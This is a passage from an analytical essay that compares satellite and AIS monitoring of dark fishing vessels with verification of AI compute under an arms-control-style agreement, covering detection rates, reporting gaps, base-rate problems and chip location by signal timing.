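The 2 percent false detection rate is for all detections, and the rate is higher among dark vessels alone. A wave or a rock sends no AIS message, so nearly every false detection is unmatched. Two percent of 63,300 vessels is about 1,270, or roughly 4 percent of the 30,000 that matched no track. That is still small, but 4 percent is the relevant rate for an officer deciding whether to send a patrol boat after an unmatched detection.

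A more serious problem is that the detection rates come from ships that were broadcasting their positions. The researchers had to use these ships because they could tell that the radar had missed a ship only if they knew where it was. But a boat that avoids attention may be wooden, like North Korea's squid boats, or may stay close to shore or work in a tight group. So 80 percent is a good estimate for an ordinary 30-meter vessel but may be too high for one whose owner is trying to hide it.

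### Counting ships that nobody saw

The Sentinel-1 satellites take few images of the open ocean, where longline vessels catch tuna on drifting lines of baited hooks. Kroodsma and colleagues ordered 24 images from the Canadian radar satellite RADARSAT-2 between August 2019 and January 2020. Fifteen covered waters north of Madagascar, and nine covered the Pacific between French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

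The radar detected 493 vessels, of which 391 matched a ship on AIS and 102 did not. It missed about a quarter of the ships that were broadcasting inside the images, so it must also have missed some that weren't broadcasting. Those ships would appear in neither set of data.

The researchers estimated the number of dark vessels from the detection rate at each length. The radar found only about 20 percent of 20-meter vessels in these images, so each one detected without a broadcast represents about five. The rate was over 90 percent at 60 meters, so each detection represents little more than one vessel. The actual calculation was more complicated because the radar's length estimates were noisy. The researchers estimated that there were 172 dark vessels north of Madagascar, give or take 30, based on 88 unmatched detections. They estimated 19 in the Pacific area, based on 14. Dark vessels accounted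 for about 35 percent of the longline activity in the first region and 10 percent in the second.

The team tested the method by setting aside some of the broadcasting ships and predicting their number from the radar detections alone, with an average error of 9 percent. That is a good result, but the test again used broadcasting ships, and Kroodsma and colleagues warn that dark vessels may be made of materials that reflect radar differently.

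The 20 percent rate for 20-meter boats is far below the 60 percent that Paolo and colleagues reported for boats of about that size. The Canadian images had pixels about 40 meters wide, while the European ones had a resolution of about 20 meters. A detection rate measured with one sensor, for one kind of target and under one set of conditions, can't be assumed to hold for another search.

A known detection rate also helps analysts interpret an image with no detections. Kroodsma and colleagues found no radar detections or AIS positions in the northern waters of Réunion, a French island in the Indian Ocean, and concluded that no large untracked fleet was working there. That conclusion is safe for a fleet of big ships, but three 20-meter boats, each with a 20 percent chance of detection, would all go undetected about half the time.

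Many of the dark longliners were probably licensed. The team compared the AIS data with tuna commissions' lists of authorized boats and found that 38 percent of Taiwan's registered vessels and 39 percent of those from the Seychelles were missing from AIS. These two fleets did about 90 percent of the fishing in the Madagascar region, so all of the dark vessels there could have come from them. But a quarter of the dark vessels there were longer than 40 meters, a size at which earlier research suggested that almost every fishing vessel has AIS. Either some crews had switched it off or more large boats lacked it than researchers had thought.

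The broadcasts also needed cleaning, because fishers attach AIS beacons to their floating lines so they can find the lines again. These two regions had several times as many beacons as ships, so an analyst who took each signal for a vessel would have looked for hundreds of ships that did not exist. A register of computing sites would probably have similar clutter, such as closed facilities and duplicate entries.

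Longline fishing is concentrated enough that about 70 images a week could cover half of it, according to Kroodsma and colleagues. They assume that dark vessels fish in the same places as broadcasting ones. This was roughly true in both their study areas, but off North Korea the AIS data showed little fishing, so anyone relying on the assumption would have aimed the satellites elsewhere.

### What repeated passes add

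A satellite that misses a ship on one pass may find it on the next. If each pass finds the ship with probability p, and a miss on one pass has no bearing on the others, the chance of missing it every time is

(1 − p)^(number of passes)

With both Sentinel-1 satellites working, one of them passed over a typical coast about every six days. A ship that stays for 30 days is therefore passed over about five times. At a detection rate of 80 percent, the chance of missing it every time is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. A ship that stays for one day has about a one-in-six chance of being passed over, so at the same detection rate the chance of detecting it is about 13 percent.

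The table gives the chance of at least one detection.

| Length of stay | 80% per pass, every 6 days | 80% per pass, every 12 days | 60% per pass, every 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13% | 7% | 10% |
| 6 days | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 12 days | 96% | 80% | 84% |
| 30 days | 99.97% | 98% | 99% |

Even a mediocre sensor is likely to detect a vessel that stays in an area for a long time, provided it passes over repeatedly. When the stay is short, detection depends mostly on the interval between passes, and a better sensor helps little. A perfect sensor that passes over every six days would still detect only 17 percent of one-day visits.

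Short visits do not bias the survey's averages. If 600 boats each visit for one day, spread over the year, a radar pass every six days will coincide with about 100 of them, and dividing that count by the number of passes gives the correct average number of boats present. The passes miss the other 500 or so, which makes the survey much less useful to a coast guard that wants to stop a particular boat than to a researcher who wants to know how busy the area is.

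The calculation assumes that the misses are unrelated, but often they won't be. Suppose the detection rate is 80 percent because the radar always detects four ships in five and always misses the fifth, which has a wooden hull. Five passes then find the same 80 percent as one pass. Timing can also cause repeated misses, because each satellite crosses a given place at about the same local time and will always miss a boat that is in harbor at that hour. The truth probably lies somewhere between unrelated misses and missing the same ships every time. Researchers could find out where by following broadcasting ships through several images and checking whether the radar keeps missing the same ones.

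Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, similarly calculates how many inspections would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site in a hidden network. The assumption that each check is independent of the others is closer to true for inspectors who choose buildings at random than for a satellite on a fixed schedule.

The six-day interval has not always held. Sentinel-1B stopped working in December 2021, which cut the supply from about 400 images a day to about 250, according to Global Fishing Watch's technical notes, *SAR object detections*. A single satellite repeats its path only every 12 days. Paolo and colleagues expected improvement from two more Sentinel-1 satellites and from NISAR, a radar mission involving NASA. All three have since reached orbit, the last in November 2025, so a six-day interval is again realistic for many coasts.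 But coverage is still uneven, because the Sentinel-1 satellites image European waters more often than others and mostly skip the open ocean.

A second kind of sensor can help detect ships that radar misses every time. In 2025 Global Fishing Watch added vessel detections from Sentinel-2, the European optical satellites. Their images show wood and fiberglass hulls as well as metal ones, and sometimes boats less than 10 meters long. Global Fishing Watch's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* reports about three times as many vessels as the radar survey and 30 percent more ocean coverage.

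Many of the additional detections may be small boats, and others come from waters that the radar did not cover, so the tripling does not mean that the dark fleet is three times as large as people thought. Optical satellites would miss a night fishery that radar can see. The announcement gives no detection rates by vessel length, which makes the new counts harder to interpret than the old ones.

### Structures that stay put

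Paolo and colleagues also mapped oil platforms, wind turbines and other structures fixed to the seabed, about 28,000 of them by the end of 2021. To separate these from ships, they took the median value of each pixel across six months of radar images, which is about 30 images at one pass every six days. A tanker that occupies a spot in three of the images leaves the median there unchanged, while a platform appears in all 30 and so remains in the combined image. The median also smooths out waves, which makes faint objects easier to see.

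The team repeated this every month and dropped objects that appeared in only one composite. A network that used both radar and optical images then sorted the structures by type with about 99 percent accuracy. Government agencies in the United States, Britain and Australia publish the locations of offshore structures, so the team could train and test its program against official records, an advantage it lacked with dark ships.

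When the researchers removed fixed objects from the vessel data, they also removed ships that had been at anchor for a long time, so ship counts based on the data exclude them.

A data center is more like the platform than the trawler. It takes months to build, so cloud on one day hardly matters, and investigators can return to it with better cameras or ask for an inspection. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs large AI data centers, already uses free Sentinel-2 images to see when builders clear the land and put up the buildings, according to its *Methodology*.

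But a data center would be harder to pick out than an offshore platform, because fixed bright spots are unusual at sea, while a data center stands among other buildings. On land, the same six-month median would remove trucks and passing clouds but keep every warehouse, factory and supermarket. The United States alone has 5.9 million commercial buildings, according to federal survey data that Parshall uses. If a program wrongly flagged just 1 percent of them, inspectors would have about 59,000 false alarms. If it also found 80 of 100 hidden sites, matching radar's detection rate for a mid-sized ship, only about one flagged building in 740 would be a hidden site.

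Extra images also help less with a building than with a ship. A trawler that pointed toward the radar on Monday may lie side-on the next week, but a data center that looks like a warehouse in one image will look like one in the next 30. The misses are therefore strongly correlated, and the repeated-pass formula greatly overestimates the chance of detection. More images help if they show something different, such as the construction phase or a new row of cooling units.

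### Has anyone measured a detection rate for data centers?

To measure a comparable detection rate for data centers, researchers would need a set of sites, including small ones, that they knew about from a source other than the images. A program or a team of analysts would then have to search a whole region, ordinary buildings included, without knowing where those sites were. Researchers would have to report the results by size, as the ship results are reported by length, along with the number of false alarms.

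No one appears to have published such a test. The nearest thing is a classifier for satellite images that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that it identified every data center in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents). It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. They caution that the 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis and assumes that nobody was trying to hide the site.

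Small samples leave a lot of room for error. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a classifier that finds 20 sites out of 20 could still have a true detection rate as low as 86 percent, and one that misses four out of four could have a true rate as high as about 53 percent. Clymer's result supports the idea that large sites are easier to find than small ones, but it doesn't show how steeply the detection rate falls between those sizes.

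That range matters for a treaty because a site with about 120 H100s, much smaller than any in Clymer's sample, could within 100 days complete a training run that the MIRI draft bans.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026), a larger but different kind of test, measured how well image-recognition models could tell data centers from airports, power plants, train stations and other infrastructure. It covered 18,756 sites around the world and used images from the same free radar and optical satellites as the fishing surveys. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6 percent on data centers. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, which here is the share of sites labeled as data centers that really are data centers.

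Each image was centered on a piece of infrastructure that volunteers had already put on a public map, and none of the categories was an ordinary building, so the model never had to pick a data center out of a city. Someone searching a country would face millions of warehouses and offices that this test left out, and would have many more chances to be wrong. Still, the result is encouraging in one respect, because it shows that even blurry 10-meter images contain some information about what a building is for.

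Catalogs of known data centers can't supply the rate either. Epoch AI finds most of its candidates through news, permits and company documents, then confirms them in satellite images. Its catalog covers sites with about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Epoch AI was looking only for the largest sites, so satellites would not necessarily miss the other 85 percent. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the group says that some data centers will be "so obscure" that no public source mentions them, and that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power.

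A treaty could help fill this gap. Once states had registered their sites, analysts could search the images without seeing the register, then count how many of the registered sites they had found. This would be like testing radar on ships that were broadcasting, and anyone could repeat the test as satellites and programs improved. *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026) already makes a similar comparison on land, checking official registries of rooftop solar panels against overhead images.

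The test would also have the same bias as the one at sea, since a registered data center has no reason to hide. Suppose analysts find 90 percent of the registered sites of a certain size and also three unregistered ones. The total number of unregistered sites is probably three or four if they are as easy to see as registered ones, and about seven if they are half as easy to see. The states in an agreement could narrow this range by disguising a few test sites and letting the analysts look for them, which fisheries researchers have not done with ships.

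## Switched-off transponders as evidence

Many dark vessels never broadcast, so researchers need radar or cameras to find them. Others broadcast for weeks and then stop, leaving a last known position and time. Fisheries researchers have tried to work out what these gaps mean. If a compute agreement required data centers to report regularly, some would miss reports too, and inspectors would have to decide which gaps warranted a visit.

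### Telling a switched-off transmitter from a lost signal

Crowded water or faulty equipment can leave the same gap in a ship's AIS track as a crew switching off the transponder. Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) write in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea* that telling these causes apart is a critical task for anyone who monitors ships remotely.

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to identify the gaps that crews had caused on purpose in fishing vessels' AIS data from 2017 to 2019. They first discarded gaps that would be hard to explain. They kept only gaps of at least 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies a lot over shorter periods. They excluded gaps within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere with one another and ships pass out of range of receivers on land. They also kept only gaps in areas with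 good reception, where satellites would normally pick up more than 10 positions a day from each ship.

As a last test, Welch and colleagues counted a gap as deliberate only if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before it. Bad reception is unlikely to explain a half-day gap after that many positions. But the test can't rule out that the transmitter suddenly broke down or lost power, rather than being switched off by the crew.

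The researchers chose this rule by testing many cutoffs on a labeled set of gaps from exactEarth, a separate AIS company. A second company's satellites help because any ship they picked up during a gap must have been transmitting. But the labels presumably also rest on radio data, since nobody on shore sees a crew turn the transmitter off.

The method flagged 55,368 silences by 5,269 vessel identities from 101 flag states. More than 40 percent of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one. The silences covered 3.2 percent of the vessels' time at sea if each is capped at two weeks, and 6.0 percent if all of their nearly 5 million hours are counted.

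Comparing countries by how long their vessels were silent can mislead. Spanish vessels were silent for up to 14 percent of their time, American vessels for up to 8 percent and Chinese vessels for up to 5 percent. Only a ship that uses AIS can switch it off, as Welch and colleagues point out, so a fleet that never broadcast would be recorded as having no silent time.

### How many of the flagged silences were deliberate

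In testing, the classifier had a precision of 0.86, so 86 percent of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. Its false-positive rate was 3.72 percent, or about one innocent gap in 27. The paper's main text does not give a detection rate, but it does give a score of 0.739 on F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × detection rate ÷ (0.25 × precision + detection rate)

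Solving for the detection rate gives about 47 percent, so the method misses slightly more than half of deliberate transponder gaps. That miss rate is acceptable if the main worry is accusing innocent crews. The scores also imply that about a third of the gaps in the test set were deliberate.

The 86 percent figure holds only if that share stays near a third. The table applies the same error rates to 10,000 hypothetical gaps. The calculation is not from the paper, and the shares of deliberate gaps in the second and third rows are invented.

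| Deliberate gaps among 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 | 1,551 | 249 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 470 | 335 | 58% |
| 100 | 47 | 368 | 11% |

In the last row, nearly nine flags in ten are wrong, although the classifier is as good as in the first. Innocent gaps are so common that the small percentage wrongly flagged outnumbers the guilty ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

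Nobody knows what share of gaps at sea are deliberate. The early filters removed many innocent ones, so 1 percent is probably too low for fishing vessels. That figure may be more accurate for a register of computing sites whose owners nearly all comply. If the test scores hold for the whole fishing dataset, about 7,800 of the 55,368 flagged gaps were innocent, and the method missed more than 50,000 deliberate ones.

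A deliberate silence may also be lawful. Suppose that one in five deliberate silences hides an offense, which is another invented figure. Then even if 86 percent of flagged silences are deliberate, only about 17 percent of flagged silences would involve an offense.

### Where crews switch off, and why

Four areas accounted for more than 40 percent of the silent hours: the waters next to Argentina's EEZ (16 percent), the Northwest Pacific (13 percent), the waters next to West African EEZs (8 percent) and the seas off Alaska (3 percent). All except the seas off Alaska are known for IUU fishing.

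Welch and colleagues looked for motives by comparing squares of ocean where ships had gone silent with squares where they had fished without going silent. They used boosted regression trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. The models had eight predictors, including distance to shore, distance to past pirate attacks, and chlorophyll, which marks water rich in plankton and therefore often in fish. Given one square of each kind, the models assigned the silent one a higher chance of silence about 83 percent of the time. They predict well where ships go silent, but why ships do so still has to be guessed from the location.

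The best predictor overall was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships waiting in one place, as they do when they take on catch. It accounted for 49 percent of the total weight in the model for all vessels. More than half of the gaps in squid boats' transponder signals happened close enough to such a ship for a transfer.

Silences also peaked at or just beyond 200 nautical miles from shore, where most EEZs end. More than 96 percent of the silences next to an EEZ were next to a foreign one. Crews do a lot of their fishing just outside these boundaries, so one would expect many silences there anyway. Welch and colleagues therefore compared the share of silences with the share of fishing, and found that the share of silences was higher off Argentina, Russia and Peru. In and around zones claimed by more than one country, silences were twice as common as the amount of fishing would suggest. The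 researchers think political disputes may leave gaps in enforcement there.

One of their examples shows the risk of reading too much into these patterns. A fishing vessel switched off its AIS but left on a beacon attached to its gear. The beacon's track showed the vessel meeting a refrigerated cargo ship, and the flag state confirmed that the two had transferred catch. The AIS silence looked highly suspicious, but both ships were authorized to make transfers in that region.

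Some crews have good reasons to switch off their transponders. For tuna purse seiners, which surround a school of fish with a net, nearness to past pirate attacks was the strongest predictor of switching off, and many of the gaps in their signals were off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea. For trawlers, the strongest predictor was chlorophyll, a sign of rich waters, which carried half the total weight of all the predictors. Trawlers can work only over shallow continental shelves, so they compete for limited space, and a captain who finds a good spot has reason to hide it from rivals. Welch and colleagues acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if some trawlers were fishing illegally in rich waters.

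In The Conversation's *When fishing boats go dark at sea, they're often committing crimes*, Heather Welch, the study's lead author, argues against a general ban on switching off transponders because it would leave crews more exposed to pirates. She argues that authorities should instead use gaps in transmission to choose which ships to inspect. The researchers' data could help, since it now arrives in real time, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Global analysis shows where fishing vessels turn off their identification devices* (2022).

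### The Oyang 77 and the Alaska trawlers

The Oyang 77, a South Korean trawler, had a history of underreporting its catch. In January and February 2019 it switched off its AIS transponder nine times at the edge of Argentina's exclusive economic zone. The first eight times, it reappeared on the high seas. The ninth time, an Argentine patrol ship found it inside the zone with its nets in the water. According to FiskerForum, the coast guard told the skipper not to haul the gear until the boarding party arrived, presumably so that officers could see it in use. The officers found about 130 tons of fish on board. The owners had to pay $600,000 in fines and costs, according to Resilience Consultora Ambiental's *State Intervention in Cases of Illegal Fishing* (2025), a report for an Argentine squid fishery project.

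The case against the ship rested on nets, fish and a position inside the boundary. Its transponder had gone silent eight times before without an arrest, though those silences look damning now. No one appears to have counted the ships that went silent at the same boundary and never crossed it. A coast guard would need that number to judge how suspicious the next silence is.

In March 2024, the Argentine navy found a Chinese fishing vessel moving slowly with its AIS off, 12 nautical miles inside the zone. The crew refused to cooperate for several hours. When inspectors boarded, they found no evidence of recent fishing, and the vessel returned to the high seas and went on working. According to the same report, Argentina's coast guard treats an unexplained loss of AIS as an "early alert", then checks other sensors and sends a ship or aircraft to investigate. The 2024 case supports investigating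 before concluding that a vessel with its AIS off has been fishing illegally.

How alarming a switched-off transponder is depends on what else the observer can see. Trawlers off Alaska switched theirs off often enough to create one of the four hot spots, but the US government could still follow them through VMS, which crews can't legally switch off and competitors can't receive. Welch and colleagues therefore conclude that the crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from one another. Off Argentina, most of the ships that switched off their transponders were foreign. Their home governments may have been tracking them by VMS, but Argentina's coast guard probably had no access to the data.

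### Albatrosses that detected ships by their radar

A ship that turns off its AIS may still be detectable by the radar it uses to avoid collisions and navigate in the dark, because a nearby receiver can pick up the pulses. Weimerskirch, Collet and colleagues (2020), in *Ocean sentinel albatrosses locate illegal vessels*, put such receivers on albatrosses, which cover enormous distances and seek out fishing boats for food.

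The team fitted loggers to 169 birds on the Crozet, Kerguelen and Amsterdam islands, French territories in the southern Indian Ocean. Each logger weighed 55 or 65 grams, less than 1 percent of the bird's weight, and held a GPS receiver, a radar detector and a satellite transmitter. On breeding adults, the detector switched on for one minute in every five. When the detector picked up radar, the logger sent its position by satellite, and French officials could see it on a website within two hours after the bird first met the ship. They then checked the position against AIS and VMS data from the licensed fleet.

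In six months the birds covered more than 47 million square kilometers and had 353 encounters with vessels. In 28.2 percent of these, no ship within 30 kilometers was broadcasting on AIS. The share was 25.8 percent inside EEZs and 36.9 percent in international waters.

The paper's title calls these ships illegal, but the data don't support that. Around Crozet and Kerguelen, where French officials had the best records, about 15 percent of encounters were with silent ships. Most of these were French Navy ships on patrol or declared fishing boats that had briefly turned off AIS but that officials recognized from VMS. The birds found no undeclared fishing vessels in either zone, but they found two around Amsterdam Island. Near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands, all 31 encounters were with silent ships, but the study had no VMS records there that could have shown that some were legitimate.

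The percentages are shares of encounters rather than of ships. Birds met some of the vessels around Crozet and Kerguelen several times, so one silent ship that attracted many birds could raise the percentages a good deal. The birds also chose their own routes. Wandering albatrosses that came within 30 kilometers of a fishing vessel went on to approach it 40 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for other ships. This helps in finding fishing boats but makes the birds' encounters a biased sample of ship traffic.

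Weimerskirch and colleagues also measured how often the loggers missed a ship. Like the test of satellite radar, theirs used only ships that were broadcasting on AIS. Birds came within 5 kilometers of such a ship on 403 occasions, and the loggers detected radar on 188 of those occasions, or 46.6 percent. The rate was 55 percent for the loggers on breeding adults and 35 percent for the others, which checked for radar only every 15 minutes.

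The method works because it detects navigation radar, which a crew needs for its own safety. A captain can switch off AIS with little risk, but sailing without radar at night or in fog risks a collision. Similarly, a data center can't run its chips without drawing electricity and getting rid of heat.

### When a data center stops reporting

Applying these studies to computing again requires inference. Suppose an agreement required every registered site to send inspectors regular reports on its chips. Power cuts, network faults, maintenance or broken hardware would prevent some reports from arriving. Inspectors could follow Welch and colleagues and pay most attention to sites that had reported reliably and then stopped while neighboring sites on the same network kept reporting.

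They should not borrow the 12-hour cutoff, which reflects the movement of satellites. A cutoff for computing should depend on how much work the chips could do during the gap. The table shows how long a site would need to reach two of the thresholds in the MIRI draft, under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed and utilization.

| H100s at the site | Time to 10^22 FLOP (monitoring required) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (training run banned) |
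|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

A small site could stop reporting for a day without much cause for concern, but a site with 10,000 chips could exceed the monitoring threshold during a short network fault, so the largest sites would need the shortest permitted gaps. Developers can also pause a training run and resume it later. Several short gaps might therefore matter more than one long one, and inspectors would have to add up the hours a site fails to report over months.

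Short limits bring back the base-rate problem, because brief faults are much more common than long ones. If only 1 percent of silences were deliberate and inspectors could sort them no better than Welch and colleagues' classifier, they would make about nine visits for every deliberate silence they found. That may be tolerable for inspections, since visiting a known address is easier than chasing a trawler across the South Atlantic, but the same evidence would be too weak to justify sanctions. Even a deliberate silence would not show what the chips had been used for, and inspectors would not notice a silence from a site that had never been registered.

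An agreement on AI computing power could, however, make a gap in reporting a breach in itself. At sea, a gap often can't be treated that way, because switching off a transponder is generally not illegal on its own, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*. AIS rules vary, so an officer who sees a gap may not know whether the ship was required to broadcast.

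Argentina has a clearer rule. A measure in the Boletín Oficial, the country's official gazette, defines the speeds and maneuvers that count as compatible with illegal fishing. A foreign vessel moving at less than six knots inside the zone is presumed to be breaking the law, according to FiskerForum's *Massive fine sets a new precedent* (2026). Under such criteria, the authorities fined the Boa Feng, a vessel registered in Vanuatu, $900,000 without boarding it. A compute agreement could be just as specific about who must report, how often, how long a gap may last and how much notice an operator must give before maintenance.

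The penalty for silence would also have to be high enough. If a slow track brings a $900,000 fine and a missing track brings nothing, a captain who plans to fish illegally should turn off the transmitter. Suppose that honest reports would always expose a banned training run, and that inspectors would still discover a fraction q of the runs that operators hid by going silent. Silence then pays unless

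penalty for silence > (1 − q) × penalty for the banned run

If inspectors discovered one hidden run in five, the penalty for silence would have to exceed 80 percent of the penalty for the run. That would be very harsh on an operator whose network failed. An agreement with penalties this large would need a way for innocent operators to clear themselves, such as a prompt inspection or records from the power company.

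Data center operators would have reasons to resist public reporting. It could reveal to rivals when a company had begun a large training run, and to thieves or saboteurs where the most valuable chips were. Fishing crews have similar worries, and VMS addresses them by keeping vessel positions private. A private channel for data centers would remove the best excuse for not reporting, though inspectors would still have to guard against false reports.

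But if each site reported only to its own government, rivals in a compute agreement would be in the position of Argentina's coast guard, unable to see the other side's reports. The reports would need to go to inspectors both sides trust, or to inspectors from the other side, but stay hidden from competing companies.

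## False positions, borrowed identities and the location of AI chips

A crew that wants to hide can also leave its transponder on and broadcast a false position or identity. This leaves no gap in the track, so an analyst who looks only for gaps will miss it. False reports would also be a risk under an agreement to limit computing power. Some researchers and lawmakers therefore want AI chips to provide proof of their approximate location, so that nobody has to rely on the owner's report.

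### Why AIS carries false information

An AIS transmitter gets its position from a satellite-navigation receiver and its identity from settings that a person types in. The main identifier is the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI), a nine-digit number that normally belongs to one ship. An ordinary AIS message contains no proof that it came from the ship with that number or from the position it gives. This matters little for avoiding collisions, since a captain has no reason to mislead nearby ships, but it is a problem for fisheries officers, who use the same data to watch people who may have good reason to mislead them.

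False data can also enter a tracking system without any radio signal. In 2019 and 2020, somebody submitted realistic but invented AIS positions for sailboats in simulated ocean races to a public tracking site that gathers data from contributors. The imaginary boats appeared alongside real traffic, hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, analysts became suspicious because shore antennas, which usually reach about 60 miles at most, had supposedly received the signals.

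### Ships that were somewhere else

SeafoodSource reports that false positions from fishing vessels most often involve a simple shift in latitude and longitude. The track keeps the natural shape of a fishing trip but appears in the wrong place, sometimes on land. Analysts at Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, a non-profit that studies satellite images, have seen tracks of ships apparently crossing Antarctica and circling in the Utah desert. Global Fishing Watch's *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes* describes others near San Francisco, thousands of miles from the ships' true locations. A faulty transmitter or outside interference can also cause such errors, so a false position is not proof of fraud. In most cases the analysts could work out the ship's true position.

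Other false tracks come from a computer program. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who works with both groups, caught the Russian-flagged tanker Kapitan Schemilkin broadcasting invented coordinates. Its track lacked the usual small changes in course and speed, and the antennas that received its signal were well out of range of the reported position.

Bergman's largest investigation concerned warships. In February 2021, AIS data showed nine Swedish Navy vessels on maneuvers in the Baltic, but the navy confirmed that the positions were false. Bergman found a pattern that distinguished the false messages from genuine ones, then searched the global AIS database for it. Nearly 100 naval vessels, most of them American or European, had tracks with the same pattern between August 2020 and July 2021.

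The analysts then looked for satellite images taken at the same moments. They found usable images for 15 ships from seven countries, and in every case the sea was empty where the suspicious track put the ship. For times when the same ships' broadcasts looked normal, the images always showed a vessel in the right place. This second check makes the result much more convincing, because it shows that the satellites could see these ships.

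One of the 15 was the Bruce C. Heezen, a 100-meter American survey ship. A radar image from September 18, 2020, showed no ship at its supposed position, though two trawlers of 35 and 27 meters were visible nearby. The false track entered the Baltic on September 23, and four days later a genuine signal came from the coast of Virginia. The crossing is at least 3,400 nautical miles, so the ship would have had to average about 35 knots, far too fast for a survey vessel.

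An empty radar image is weaker evidence of a false position for a small boat than for a large ship, because radar often misses small boats. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 broadcast positions are false. If radar detects 60 percent of the boats, the rate Paolo and colleagues found for the smallest ones, it would find nothing at the 10 false positions and at about 396 of the 990 true ones, so only about one empty spot in 40 would be a false position. At the 95 percent rate for large ships, about one in six would be. Bergman's evidence is stronger than these figures suggest because he checked only tracks that already looked wrong for another reason.

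Nobody has established who made the warship tracks or why. Several showed NATO ships inside Russian or disputed waters, where a real visit might have caused a confrontation. Fabricated data can make an innocent party look guilty, and a rival might have a motive to do this under a compute agreement.

### Copied and changed identities

Whoever faked the warship tracks used the ships' real identity numbers, which anyone can find on tracking sites or Wikipedia. On June 18 and 19, 2021, the British destroyer Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen were docked in Odessa, in view of a live webcam, but AIS data showed both sailing to a naval base in Russian-occupied Crimea.

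Warships are easy to check in this way because people like to photograph them, but no webcam covers a squid boat that spends months on the high seas. If two fishing vessels use one number, the best clue is usually a track that jumps between two places at an impossible speed. An analyst can infer from this that the number is shared, but not which boat it belongs to. A satellite image can sometimes help, for example if the number is registered to a 25-meter boat and the ship in the picture is 70 meters long. Radar measures length too roughly to distinguish two boats of similar size, so an inspector would have to look at the hull and papers in port.

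Changing a ship's name and flag is often legal, but it makes the ship harder to follow. The MMSI contains a country code, so a ship that changes its flag normally gets a new number and appears in the tracking data as a different vessel. Global Fishing Watch reports that analysts have clearly identified many vessels with inconsistent AIS details by combining the broadcasts with official registers. This method depends on accurate registers and doesn't work for a boat that no country has registered.

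### How a chip can prove roughly where it is

AI chips could avoid some of these problems because a manufacturer can build a private key into each one. This is a secret number that the chip uses to sign messages and never reveals. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't forge one. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which new chips, or small processors added beside existing ones, would use these keys to answer servers around the world.

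A server at a known location sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs the number and sends it back. A valid signature shows which chip answered, and because the number is new, nobody can pass off a recording of an earlier reply. The server also times the exchange. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

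maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. A strict inspector might allow for 1,500 km, because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond.

Suppose a company has permission to send chips to Singapore, and there is a server nearby. A chip that replies to the server in 2 milliseconds is within 200 km of it by fiber. If somebody had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

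A chip can't reply to a signal before the signal reaches it, so busy networks and indirect cable routes can only make the chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. Because a slow reply may mean only that the network was congested, inspectors can ask repeatedly and keep the fastest reply. If one reply in ten gets through without delay, 50 attempts have a 99.5 percent chance of producing at least one undelayed reply.

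More servers narrow the area further. If two servers are 1,500 km apart, and the chip's replies put it within 1,000 km of one and 800 km of the other, the chip must be where the two circles overlap. That overlap is a strip 300 km wide, measured along the line between the servers.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, describes timed replies as harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise. With timed replies, the verifier does the measuring, whereas a GPS receiver works out its own position and the verifier has to trust what it reports, much as with AIS.

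In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) who compared ways of locating chips. They considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed replies met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. That result depends on the researchers' assumptions about smugglers. Feldgoise still wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious cases, and warns that timed replies have serious limitations.

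CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a short delay in a router matters. For export controls, 20 miles is usually good enough to tell one country from another if there is a server close by. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China.

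A compute agreement would need to verify more than which country the chips are in. The MIRI draft requires chips to be in a declared facility, and a circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 3,200 square kilometers, an area larger than Luxembourg. An operator could move chips from a declared building to an undeclared one across town, and the servers would not reliably detect the move.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

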